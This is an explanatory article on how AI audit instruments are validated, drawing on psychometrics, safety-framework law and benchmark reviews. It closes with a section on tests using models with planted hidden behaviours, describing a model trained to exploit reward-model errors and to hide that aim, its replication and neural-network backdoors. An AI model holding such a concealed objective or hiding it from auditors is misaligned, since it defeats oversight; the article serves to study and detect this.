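# Validating AI audit instruments against cases with known ground truth

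## What an audit instrument is and what it means for one to work

An AI audit instrument is a tool, rubric, benchmark or procedure that turns evidence about an AI system, or about the company that develops it, into a judgement about safety. The judgement may be a letter grade for a company's safety policy, a score for how often a model misbehaves, or a pass or fail. Validating the instrument means finding out whether those judgements are right. The most direct way is to apply it to cases where the correct answer, called the ground truth, is already known independently of the instrument.

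The problem is older than AI. Psychologists have long had to show that a test score measures what it is supposed to measure, and financial regulators have had to ask whether auditors caught the errors in the accounts they approved. A detailed, costly and consistent instrument can still fail to separate good cases from bad, as a careful-looking checklist does when it gives every company a middling grade.

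### Kinds of instrument

Some instruments probe a model directly. Petri, for instance, is a language-model agent that expands each short seed instruction into a conversation of several turns with another model, then scores the transcripts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which tests auditing tools on models with planted hidden behaviours, ran Petri with 106 seed instructions on each model and kept the 50 transcripts that scored highest for concerning and bizarre behaviour. Petri's default seeds mostly stage high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, which limits what it can find.

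A benchmark gives a model a standard set of tasks or scenarios and produces a score. Another language model often marks free-text answers. Sheshadri and colleagues used a benchmark like this to confirm that their models had acquired the behaviours they were trained to have. Their software generated scenarios likely to bring out a given behaviour, and a language model rated each response from 0 to 10. Each model's score was the fraction of 50 scenarios in which its response was rated 5 or higher. Such a score depends on the marker as well as the model being tested, and a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether it reflects the model's behaviour or the marker's mistakes.

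Auditors often use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria with scoring rules, to grade documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores came with a supporting quotation and a reason. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have reached only 54%. The team warns that the scores record whether a commitment is present, which reveals little about its quality, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents.

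Someone has to look inside a company to learn what it does in practice. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a rubric with seven criteria and grades from A to F. It suggests that one way to apply the rubric is an audit, in which a third party sees confidential information and talks to key staff before grading. California has since written inspections of this general kind into law. Two acts signed in September 2026 define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may carry one out.

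### Safety frameworks and the law

Stelling and colleagues graded safety frameworks, which are policies in which a developer sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Alaga and colleagues find that a framework usually describes four things: the ways the company's systems could cause a catastrophe, the tests it will run for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it will apply at each level of capability (including the point at which it will stop), and the arrangements meant to keep it to its own policy. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but two bodies of law now rely on them, so officials may have to judge whether a framework is any good.

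In California the law is SB 53, enacted in September 2025. Its central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and forbids materially false statements about that compliance. These are developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but its backers dropped that requirement to meet objections, according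 to a California Assembly committee analysis.

SB 813, one of the two September acts, brought back outside assessment in 2026. It sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise and stay independent of the companies they assess. They must also "use credible methodologies", according to a summary from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor. The responsible state agency has until 1 January 2028 to take the steps the act requires for selecting and regulating these organisations, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In November the state government proposed making independent testing and verification mandatory throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

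The European Union takes a similar approach through its Code of Practice, a voluntary means of complying with the EU AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, companies with the most advanced models adopt a framework, give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, and reassess the framework at least every twelve months once a model is on the market. The reassessment covers whether the measures suit the risks (adequacy) and whether the company has followed them (adherence). The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

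The Code requires tests of models to have internal validity (accurate results within the test setting), external validity (results that are a guide to behaviour outside it) and reproducibility. For the assessment of a framework, it uses only the word "appropriate". Neither that word nor California's "credible" can be given a concrete meaning without some way of checking an assessor's verdicts.

### Telling flawed cases from sound ones

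Checking verdicts requires deciding what counts as flawed. The Code's distinction shows how easily the meaning of "flawed" can shift, since one company may follow a poor policy to the letter while another ignores an excellent one. A rubric applied only to the published text might catch the poor policy, but it cannot catch the failure to follow the excellent one, and a fair test would not require it to.

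Once the definition is fixed, every case the instrument judges falls into one of four cells.

| | The case is flawed | The case is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **The instrument flags it** | True alarm | False alarm |
| **The instrument passes it** | Miss | Correct pass |

Two rates come from reading down the columns.

Sensitivity = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + misses)

Specificity = correct passes ÷ (correct passes + false alarms)

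Sensitivity is the share of flawed cases that the instrument flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that it passes. Neither means much alone, since an instrument that flags every case has a sensitivity of 100%. If an instrument flags 90% of flawed cases and also 90% of sound ones, its flags don't help tell the two apart. A useful instrument has to flag flawed cases more often than sound ones, and an experiment that contains only flawed cases cannot show whether it does.

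Someone who receives an alarm wants to know something else, namely how likely the alarm is to be true. That figure comes from reading along the top row:

Share of alarms that are true = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

It depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are flawed. Written with the base rate, the formula is:

Share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

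Suppose an instrument's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and 5% of cases are flawed. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound. The instrument correctly flags 45 of the flawed cases (90%) and wrongly flags 95 of the sound ones (10%). Only 45 of the 140 flags, or about 32%, are therefore correct, even though the instrument classifies 90% of both groups correctly.

In this example, raising specificity would increase the share of alarms that are true far more than raising sensitivity would. Raising sensitivity to 100% would lift that share only to about 34%, while raising specificity from 90% to 99% would lift it to about 83%. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide here. An instrument that passed all 1,000 cases would catch nothing, yet it would be 95% accurate, compared with 90% for the instrument in the example.

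Passes become unreliable when flaws are common, just as alarms do when flaws are rare. If 900 of 1,000 cases are flawed, the same instrument passes 90 of the flawed cases and 90 of the 100 sound ones, so half of its passes are wrong. This may be the more realistic worry for safety frameworks. Their median score on one rubric is 18%, so most of them quite possibly fall short of any standard a regulator would choose. A pass would then need as much suspicion as an alarm does in the first example.

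Researchers who build a test set also choose its base rate, and a convenient choice is to make half the cases flawed and half sound. At that rate, 90% of the example instrument's alarms are correct. The percentage would be lower in a population where flaws are rare. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better to such a population, provided that its flaws resemble those in the test set.

### Moving the pass mark

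Most instruments produce a score, and someone then chooses a threshold, such as 5 out of 10 in the AuditBench measure. Among the twelve frameworks, every company would have failed at a pass mark of 40% and passed at 5%, with the same rubric and documents.

An invented example shows what moving the line does. Let sound documents score 60 points on average and flawed ones 40, with enough spread in both groups (a standard deviation of 7.8 points on a bell curve) for the scores to overlap. Documents below the pass mark draw an alarm. For 1,000 documents, 50 of them flawed, the results are roughly these:

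| Pass mark | Flawed documents caught | Flawed documents missed | Sound documents flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 83% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| 60 | 50 | 0 | 475 | 9.5% |

A stricter pass mark reduces misses but increases false alarms, and a laxer one does the reverse. Moving the pass mark can't reduce both, because it doesn't change how well the instrument tells flawed cases from sound ones. Statisticians describe that ability by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible pass mark. The area under the resulting curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen flawed case scores worse than a randomly chosen sound one. The area is 0.5 for random guessing, 1 for perfect separation, and about 0.965 for the documents in the example.

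The right threshold for raising an alarm depends on the consequences of false alarms and misses. Accepting 95 false alarms to catch 45 flawed documents may be reasonable if an alarm only triggers a closer look, but it would be hard to defend if an alarm triggers a fine or blocks a product. A miss could mean that a dangerous model goes on sale with a certificate. Two instruments that discriminate equally well can have very different sensitivities if their thresholds differ, so a fair comparison needs both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, or the whole ROC curve.

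### Where ground truth comes from

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which column each case belongs in. Such knowledge about AI systems and their developers is scarce, and there are four main ways to get it.

Researchers can plant a flaw, by training a model to behave badly or cutting a safeguard out of a document, and keep the unaltered versions as sound cases. This is the surest way to know which cases are flawed, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones or differ from them in other ways.

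A panel of experts can study each case and rule on it. But the experts may share the assumptions of the people who wrote the instrument. If they do, agreement between the panel and the instrument reflects those assumptions and doesn't establish that either is right.

Later outcomes, such as an accident caused by a model or a company's correction of accounts that its auditor approved, provide a check that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Serious outcomes are rare, slow to arrive and partly a matter of luck, so a reckless developer can go years without one. Access is also limited in California, where SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from public records law and has the state publish only anonymised totals, beginning in 2027, so outsiders will not be able to use those totals to match incidents to the ratings of particular companies.

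Finally, a second team can inspect the same case with more time, access or skill, and treat its findings as the correct answer. This method is only as reliable as the second team, which can miss the same things as the first.

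## What psychological testing teaches about validating an instrument

Anxiety and intelligence can't be observed directly, so psychologists had no ground truth to check their tests against and had to find other ways to show that a test measured the intended attribute. A rubric for safety frameworks raises the same difficulty. Stelling and colleagues could check what each company had written, but no record exists of how well companies actually manage their risks, which is what most readers of the scores want to know.

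### Tests without an answer key

Psychologists once commonly defined a test's validity as its correlation with some outside fact, which they called the criterion. (Rubric writers also use "criterion" for a single scored line, which psychologists call an item.) For example, an employer who gives applicants a puzzle with wooden blocks only wants the score to predict how well they will work. Other tests, such as spelling tests, needed no criterion if their questions fairly sampled the subject.

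Neither approach suited tests of personality. From 1950 to 1954, an American Psychological Association committee worked on what evidence publishers should gather before releasing a test, and it added a new kind, construct validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, explains the idea at length. A construct is an attribute that psychologists assume people have and expect test performance to reflect.

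Their paper describes a psychologist who wants to know whether counting the dots in a figure during a drawing test indicates compulsive rigidity. The obvious criterion is a psychiatrist's rating of the same patients, but the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so there is no reason to treat the rating as the truth and question only the test. Checking the psychiatrist against a better criterion would raise the same problem for that criterion.

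Cronbach and Meehl's solution was to rely on a theory, which they called a nomological network. It is a set of statements connecting the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, the results together make anxiety the better explanation, though none of them is enough on its own.

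A theory for a framework rubric might be that a company with good risk management will write specific limits into its policy, run the tests it promised before releasing a model, and employ staff who can explain what happens when a model crosses a limit. Rubric scores should then correlate with completed tests and well-informed staff, but only weakly with the size of the legal department.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl offered three explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was badly designed. If high-scoring companies reported more incidents than low-scoring ones, the rubric might be worthless, or careful companies might notice more incidents. Anyone who keeps the rubric and changes the theory instead has to test the new theory on new data. Cronbach and Meehl held that until such evidence exists, users are not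 justified in basing final decisions on a test, though they may treat its results as suggestions to follow up. Regulators could reasonably treat an untested rubric the same way.

A poor criterion can still be a good place to start. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot things felt, then found that thermometers gave more regular results than touch did. Similarly, early intelligence tests were accepted because they agreed with teachers' opinions, and psychologists later trusted the tests over the teachers. Expert opinion of safety frameworks might serve as a first check on a rubric in the same way. However, melting points and gas pressures helped confirm the thermometer, and the study of AI risk management doesn't yet have anything that regular to check a rubric against.

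### Known groups and discriminating items

One of the simplest checks is the known-groups test, in which researchers compare groups that ought to differ. Thurstone and Chave gave their scale of attitudes towards the church to church members and to people who did not attend. If the groups had scored alike, the result would have cast serious doubt on the scale. Cronbach and Meehl point out that perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because some people attend a church they dislike. They would likewise distrust an intelligence-test question that correlated at 0.95 with schoolchildren's ages.

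To test a rubric that scores frameworks, researchers could compare companies whose safety procedures inspectors have seen working with companies that have barely started on theirs. The two groups' scores should differ on average and overlap somewhat. But the established companies will probably also have longer and better-edited documents. Unless researchers compare documents of similar length and polish, a rubric that merely rewards those qualities could pass the test.

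Suppose that rubric scores correlate at 0.40 with document length, and that length has nothing to do with good risk management as the rubric's writers define it. Squaring the correlation, as Cronbach and Meehl do, gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to what the rubric is meant to measure.

Item discrimination applies a similar idea to individual items in a rubric. If an item is useful for ranking companies, those that do well on the rest of the rubric should usually do better on it. Researchers test this by correlating marks on the item with the total for all the other items. A cruder version subtracts the pass rate of the lowest-scoring companies from that of the highest-scoring ones. If three of the four top-scoring companies satisfy an item and one of the four lowest does, its discrimination is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. An item that every company fails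 has a discrimination of zero and cannot help with ranking, but a regulator may still want it as a minimum requirement.

This method is weak because it uses the rubric's own total as the standard. If all sixty-five items rewarded fluent writing, they would still discriminate very well. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency can even lower validity, and it supports a test only if the theory predicts that the parts go together. There is no obvious reason why a company with excellent computer security should also have an independent board.

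Small samples are a further obstacle. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies, and with a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Many good items would fall short by chance.

Publishing a rubric creates another problem, which psychologists call coaching. A coached pupil's higher score is genuine if the pupil's schoolwork improves too, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Similarly, a company that reads a rubric deserves a higher mark if it then starts running better tests, but not if it only copies the rubric's phrases into its policy.

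### Crossing traits with methods

A score always depends partly on the method used to obtain it. In 1920, the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed that raters' general impressions of a person influenced their ratings of each specific trait, which is called the "halo effect". In his study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which seems too high to reflect the relationship between the traits themselves.

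Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a design that exposes the leak. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compute every correlation among the results. For a framework rubric, the traits might be safeguards and governance, and the methods might be scoring the published document and inspecting the company. These invented figures show what could go wrong:

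| Pair of scores | What the pair shares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards from the document, safeguards from the inspection | Trait | 0.30 |
| Safeguards from the document, governance from the document | Method | 0.75 |
| Safeguards from the document, governance from the inspection | Neither | 0.25 |

Compared with the other figures, the 0.30 gives the rubric almost no support, although it would look like modest support on its own. The document's safeguards score correlates with the inspected safeguards only slightly more strongly than with inspected governance, and it mostly reflects whatever makes a document score well in general.

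Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for a matrix like this:

1. Scores for the same trait by different methods correlate, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Those correlations exceed the ones between scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. They also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in much the same pattern whichever method the researchers use.

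The first tests convergent validity, and the others test discriminant validity, which means that a score is distinct from things it is not supposed to measure.

Psychological tests often failed when checked against real data. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78. Scores for the same four traits on a word-association test correlated with the classmates' ratings of the matching trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. A test of "social intelligence" showed no sign of measuring anything separate from general mental alertness. Its parts correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a mental alertness test at 0.29 to 0.48.

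AI safety scores may have the same problem. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capability. In the paper's own trait-by-method comparison, harm benchmarks met the third requirement in only four of ten categories of harm.

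Campbell and Fiske also put reliability and validity at two ends of one scale. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. When two raters apply the same rubric to the same document, their methods are very similar, so even strong agreement is mainly evidence of reliability.

### Contaminated criteria and noisy scores

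Comparing a score with an outside fact can mislead if that fact already depends on the score. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. Campbell and Fiske's own best example of successful measurement contains a case of it. In a study of clinical psychologists, assessment staff, teammates and the subjects themselves rated 124 people on 22 traits. Staff and teammates agreed at 0.71 on assertiveness and 0.82 on talkativeness, while teammates and the subjects agreed at 0.46 on assertiveness and 0.43 on talkativeness.

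The staff could see the teammates' ratings before giving their own. That probably doesn't fully explain the 0.82 agreement between the two groups, because both judged the subjects from outside and each group's figures averaged three judges. But nobody can tell how much of the agreement was independent, so Campbell and Fiske gave most weight to the comparison between the teammates' ratings and the subjects' ratings of themselves.

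The same problem can arise with frameworks. Suppose a regulator reads the published scores, sends inspectors to the lowest-scoring companies, and finds most of its violations there. The scores will then appear to predict violations even if every company commits them equally often. Experts who rank the companies from memory contaminate their ranking in the same way if they have already read a league table. To prevent this, researchers can select companies for inspection at random and keep the inspectors from seeing the scores.

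Contamination makes a rubric look better than it is. Random error in the measurements makes it look worse, by an amount that a formula can estimate:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the criterion)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in a set of scores that is not random error. The formula works because a correlation is the extent to which two measures vary together, divided by how widely each one spreads. Random errors widen both spreads but, on average, don't change how much the measures vary together, so they shrink the correlation, an effect called attenuation.

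Suppose the true correlation between framework quality and inspectors' findings is 0.70, the rubric's reliability is 0.67 and the inspections' reliability is 0.80. Multiplying the reliabilities gives 0.536, whose square root is about 0.73. A perfect correlation would therefore appear as about 0.73, and the true correlation of 0.70 would appear as 0.70 × 0.73, or about 0.51.

With twelve companies, a correlation of 0.51 is below the 0.58 needed for statistical significance. A team could therefore study a useful rubric carefully, get exactly the result that theory predicts, and still report no reliable relationship. The twelve frameworks also all scored between 8% and 34%, and Campbell and Fiske note that correlations fall when a sample covers only part of the range.

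Researchers can also reverse the formula, dividing 0.51 by 0.73 to recover the 0.70. This is a legitimate way to study whether two attributes are related, but a regulator has to act on the scores it gets, errors included. The calculation also requires the errors to be independent. If the same person scored the document and did the inspection, one mistaken impression could affect both, and the observed correlation might be higher than the true one.

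### From validating tests to validating claims

By the end of the century the separate kinds of validity had merged into one. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called the old division into content, criterion and construct validity fragmented and incomplete. He defined validity as a single overall judgement of how far evidence and theory justify the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. This judgement covered the social consequences of using a test as well as the meaning of its scores.

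Messick's view would widen the job of anyone validating a framework rubric. If a rubric gives marks for firm promises, companies may add promises and prepare to keep them. Or, because California fines companies for broken commitments, they may decide that a vague policy is safer and accept a lower mark. On Messick's view, the validator has to find out which happens, because a rubric that graded documents accurately but made them vaguer would be a poor basis for action.

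*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, adopted the unified view but gave consequences a narrower role. Under the 2014 edition, a bad consequence counts against validity only if it comes from a fault in what the scores measure. Suppose small companies do badly on a rubric. If they really manage risk less well, their low marks are no evidence against the rubric. If they do badly because the rubric rewards legal prose that only large companies can afford, the scores reflect something irrelevant and the intended interpretation fails.

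The 2014 edition lists five sources of evidence. Applied to a framework rubric, they might look like this:

| Source of evidence | Example for a framework rubric |
|---|---|
| Content | Specialists check that the items cover the important parts of risk management and nothing else |
| Response processes | Observers watch whether raters mark the commitment itself or the quality of the writing |
| Internal structure | Items on one topic go together more closely than items on different topics |
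| Relations to other variables | Scores differ between known groups and agree with independent inspections |
| Consequences | Researchers follow what companies change after receiving a score |

Under these standards, nobody should speak of "the validity of the test" without specifying an interpretation and a use. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". A rubric might be valid for tracking how one company's policy changes from year to year but invalid for deciding whether the company may sell its next model.

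*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) turns this principle into a procedure. The evaluator first writes down every step in the reasoning from observed performance to decision, then checks each one. Under this framework, an interpretation does not count as valid if it has not been clearly stated or if it depends on a doubtful assumption.

For a regulator that wants to approve every company scoring above 60%, the chain has roughly four links:

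- **Scoring:** the raters applied the rules correctly to the text in front of them.
- **Generalisation:** other competent raters, and other reasonable items on the same topics, would have produced much the same score.
- **Extrapolation:** companies with better documents manage risk better in practice.
- **Decision:** approving companies above 60%, and refusing the rest, does more good than harm.

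Stelling and colleagues give a quotation and a reason for every mark, which helps readers check the scoring. It does not support the extrapolation, which is where the team's own caution about companies' practice applies. The 2014 standards state explicitly that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not reduce the need for evidence about the rest. This is the most practical lesson AI auditors could take from psychology, because scoring and generalisation are easy to study from a desk, while studying extrapolation requires access to a company's internal workings.

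### Whether safety is there to be measured

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that validity theory had strayed from its subject. They defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. Correlations may help researchers discover such a cause, but they are not the same as validity. If rich companies have both longer policies and better safety teams, policy length will correlate with safety team quality without measuring it.

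*The End of Construct Validity*, a later attack on the same target, argues that the rival view, which defines validity as the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, leads to absurd results. Under this view, measurements of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things released, "were valid" until chemists refuted the theory, although phlogiston never existed. The interpretation that a test measures nothing could also have excellent construct validity.

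A defender of Kane's approach can accept the phlogiston example, because in that approach "valid" means justified by the available evidence, and a justified interpretation can still be wrong. An auditor can never compare a score with the truth directly, so auditors need some standard for accepting claims whatever "valid" means. Some uses of a score don't require an underlying attribute. An insurer who wants to predict insurance claims can use any score that predicts them. When an interpretation does assume a real attribute, as most interpretations of safety ratings do, the argument must also support the claim that the attribute exists.

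Part of this dispute is about what the word "validity" should mean. Borsboom and colleagues' requirement that the attribute cause the scores still matters in practice, because an argument built only from correlations might accept page count as a valid measure. *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) relates both positions to scientific realism, broadly the belief that successful theories describe things that exist even when nobody can observe them. Cronbach and Meehl were more cautious on that point, holding that researchers adopt a construct but never prove it correct.

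One possible cause of a safety framework's score is the quality of the company's risk management. Engineers who have thought hard about dangerous capabilities write specific limits into the policy, and raters then give it a high mark. The causal definition of validity fits this case fairly well, and it explains why coaching is so damaging. Once a company writes its policy to match the rubric, the rubric causes the score, which no longer depends on risk management even if the two correlated strongly last year.

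The "safety" of a model is a harder case. A model may refuse to help with fraud and pass up a chance to sabotage its operators, yet leak private information. Perhaps no single attribute produces all three results. An overall safety score would then be more like a cost-of-living index, which statisticians build by choosing goods and weights. Such an index can be useful, but no underlying attribute causes the prices it combines. On Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the score would not be a valid measure of safety, though its parts might be valid measures of narrower things. Kane's approach allows the combined score if someone can defend the choice of parts, the weights and the use. Under either approach, whoever publishes the score has to explain what went into it.

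People also mean different things by the same word. Cronbach and Meehl imagined one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence then convinces one that a test works and the other that it does not. A consumer group that wants chatbots to refuse harmful requests and a government worried about losing control of AI systems could disagree about a safety rating for the same reason, without either being wrong.

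### Reviews of AI benchmarks

AI researchers have begun to apply these ideas to their own tests. The largest review so far is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The team searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences, and 29 specialists examined the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its creators concluded.

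| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Definition contested (among those with one) | 47.8% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Benchmarks for alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values) were especially likely to have contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of all the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

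The 53.4% is probably too high, because it includes benchmarks whose creators only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, which a psychologist would regard as a hypothesis. The review is also an instrument with its own errors. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Large differences are more reliable, and the 16.0% would still be low even if many papers were miscoded.

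*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reviews 55 papers on testing AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Of these, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban picked the papers to cover the main types of failure, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole field. Caban also argues that faults multiply along the chain from task to verdict. If writing the tasks loses 30% of the valid signal, simulating users loses 20% and judging the results loses 25%, then 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 leaves 42%. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured "valid signal" in units that would make the multiplication exact. The calculation still shows why good agreement between judges at the last stage cannot make up for bad tasks at the first.

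Two earlier studies that Caban cites found faults that psychologists would recognise. One examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. A do-nothing agent is about as clear a known group as a tester could want, and running one takes almost no effort.

The other study sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% went to models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% to reliable performance. None went to self-replication, autonomous AI development or evading human oversight. If a regulator averaged a model's results over all those questions, the score might be very reliable, but it would provide no evidence about the risks that safety frameworks mainly exist to control.

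## Tests on language models with planted hidden behaviours

Unlike psychologists studying anxiety or intelligence, AI researchers can create an answer key for some kinds of flaw. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then ask auditors who don't know about the behaviour to find it.

### Seeded bugs and backdoored networks

Software engineers had the idea about fifty years earlier. Around 1970, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed error seeding, in which someone adds a known number of bugs to a program and testers search it without knowing which bugs are artificial. The share of seeded bugs they find gives an estimate of how many real ones the program contains:

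Estimated real bugs = real bugs found × (seeded bugs ÷ seeded bugs found)

If testers find 40 of 50 seeded bugs and 20 real ones, the estimate is 20 × (50 ÷ 40) = 25 real bugs, so about five have not been found. This assumes that seeded bugs are as hard to find as real ones. If seeded bugs are easier to find, the number of real bugs not yet found is probably more than five.

Mutation testing applies the idea to a program's tests. In the method DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978, software makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of altered copies that fail at least one test, excluding copies that behave the same as the original. DeMillo and colleagues expected that tests sensitive enough to catch small errors would also catch most larger ones.

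Machine-learning researchers later planted backdoors in neural networks. A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, such as a yellow sticker that makes an image classifier classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. In the TrojAI contests, which the US agencies IARPA and NIST ran from 2020, contestants submitted software that estimated how likely each network was to contain a backdoor. Half the networks in the early rounds were clean, so the organisers could count false alarms as well as misses. Unlike the contestants, the auditor of a language model usually doesn't know what kind of flaw to look for.

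### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game in which four teams searched a language model for a hidden motive. AI companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human raters would. The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring a recipe higher if it contains chocolate. They trained the model Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

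The model also exploited the other five errors, which it had never practised exploiting. Only a belief about reward models connects the 52 behaviours, so the organisers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits. Without the five held-out errors, they could not have been sure of the correct answer to their game. They then trained the model not to admit the aim.

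Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and a representative sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. After letting the teams explore freely, the organisers showed them one of the odd behaviours and asked them to identify its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with fuller access all succeeded, and the fourth failed. The key step for the successful teams was finding the small part of the training data that discussed reward-model errors. On the fastest team, one researcher needed only 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours, noted which features became active, and looked at the training documents that activated the same features.

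That win was weaker evidence for the tool than it first seemed, because the organisers found the documents just as easily by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. A later experiment was more favourable. Searching with a chocolate omelette recipe found only recipes, but the features active as the model wrote such a recipe included some about reward-model errors. The organisers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear.

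The fourth team lacked both the data and the internal access, so its failure can't show which of the two mattered more, and the team may simply have been less skilled or less lucky. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. A real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything wrong with it. The test model was also unusually likely to bring up the reward-model errors. It wrote about them in 2.4% of samples generated with no prompt, which the researchers attribute to how they trained it.

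Outsiders could not test their own tools on that model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They used the same documents and a simpler second stage of training, and their version also exploited errors it had not practised. But two techniques that had worked on the original did not work on the replication. The original had revealed something about the errors in 11.4% of samples when asked to continue a third-person description of itself, and in 1.2% when made to write the user's side of a conversation. Both rates were close to zero in the replication, so the same planted aim was much harder to detect with these techniques after slightly different training.

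Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found one internal feature that became active when the model exploited many different errors, for instance when it added needless decimal places or recommended a film. They already knew the answer when they picked this feature from the 20 most active ones. They didn't run an auditing game, so they are unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't know the answer.

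Finding the behaviours is also easier than finding the motive. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a related model describe what it has learned. On the replication, the add-on raised the number of planted behaviours that the model disclosed in its answers from 2 to 16 out of 52. But the answers never mentioned trying to please reward models, the motive at the centre of the original game.

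### AuditBench

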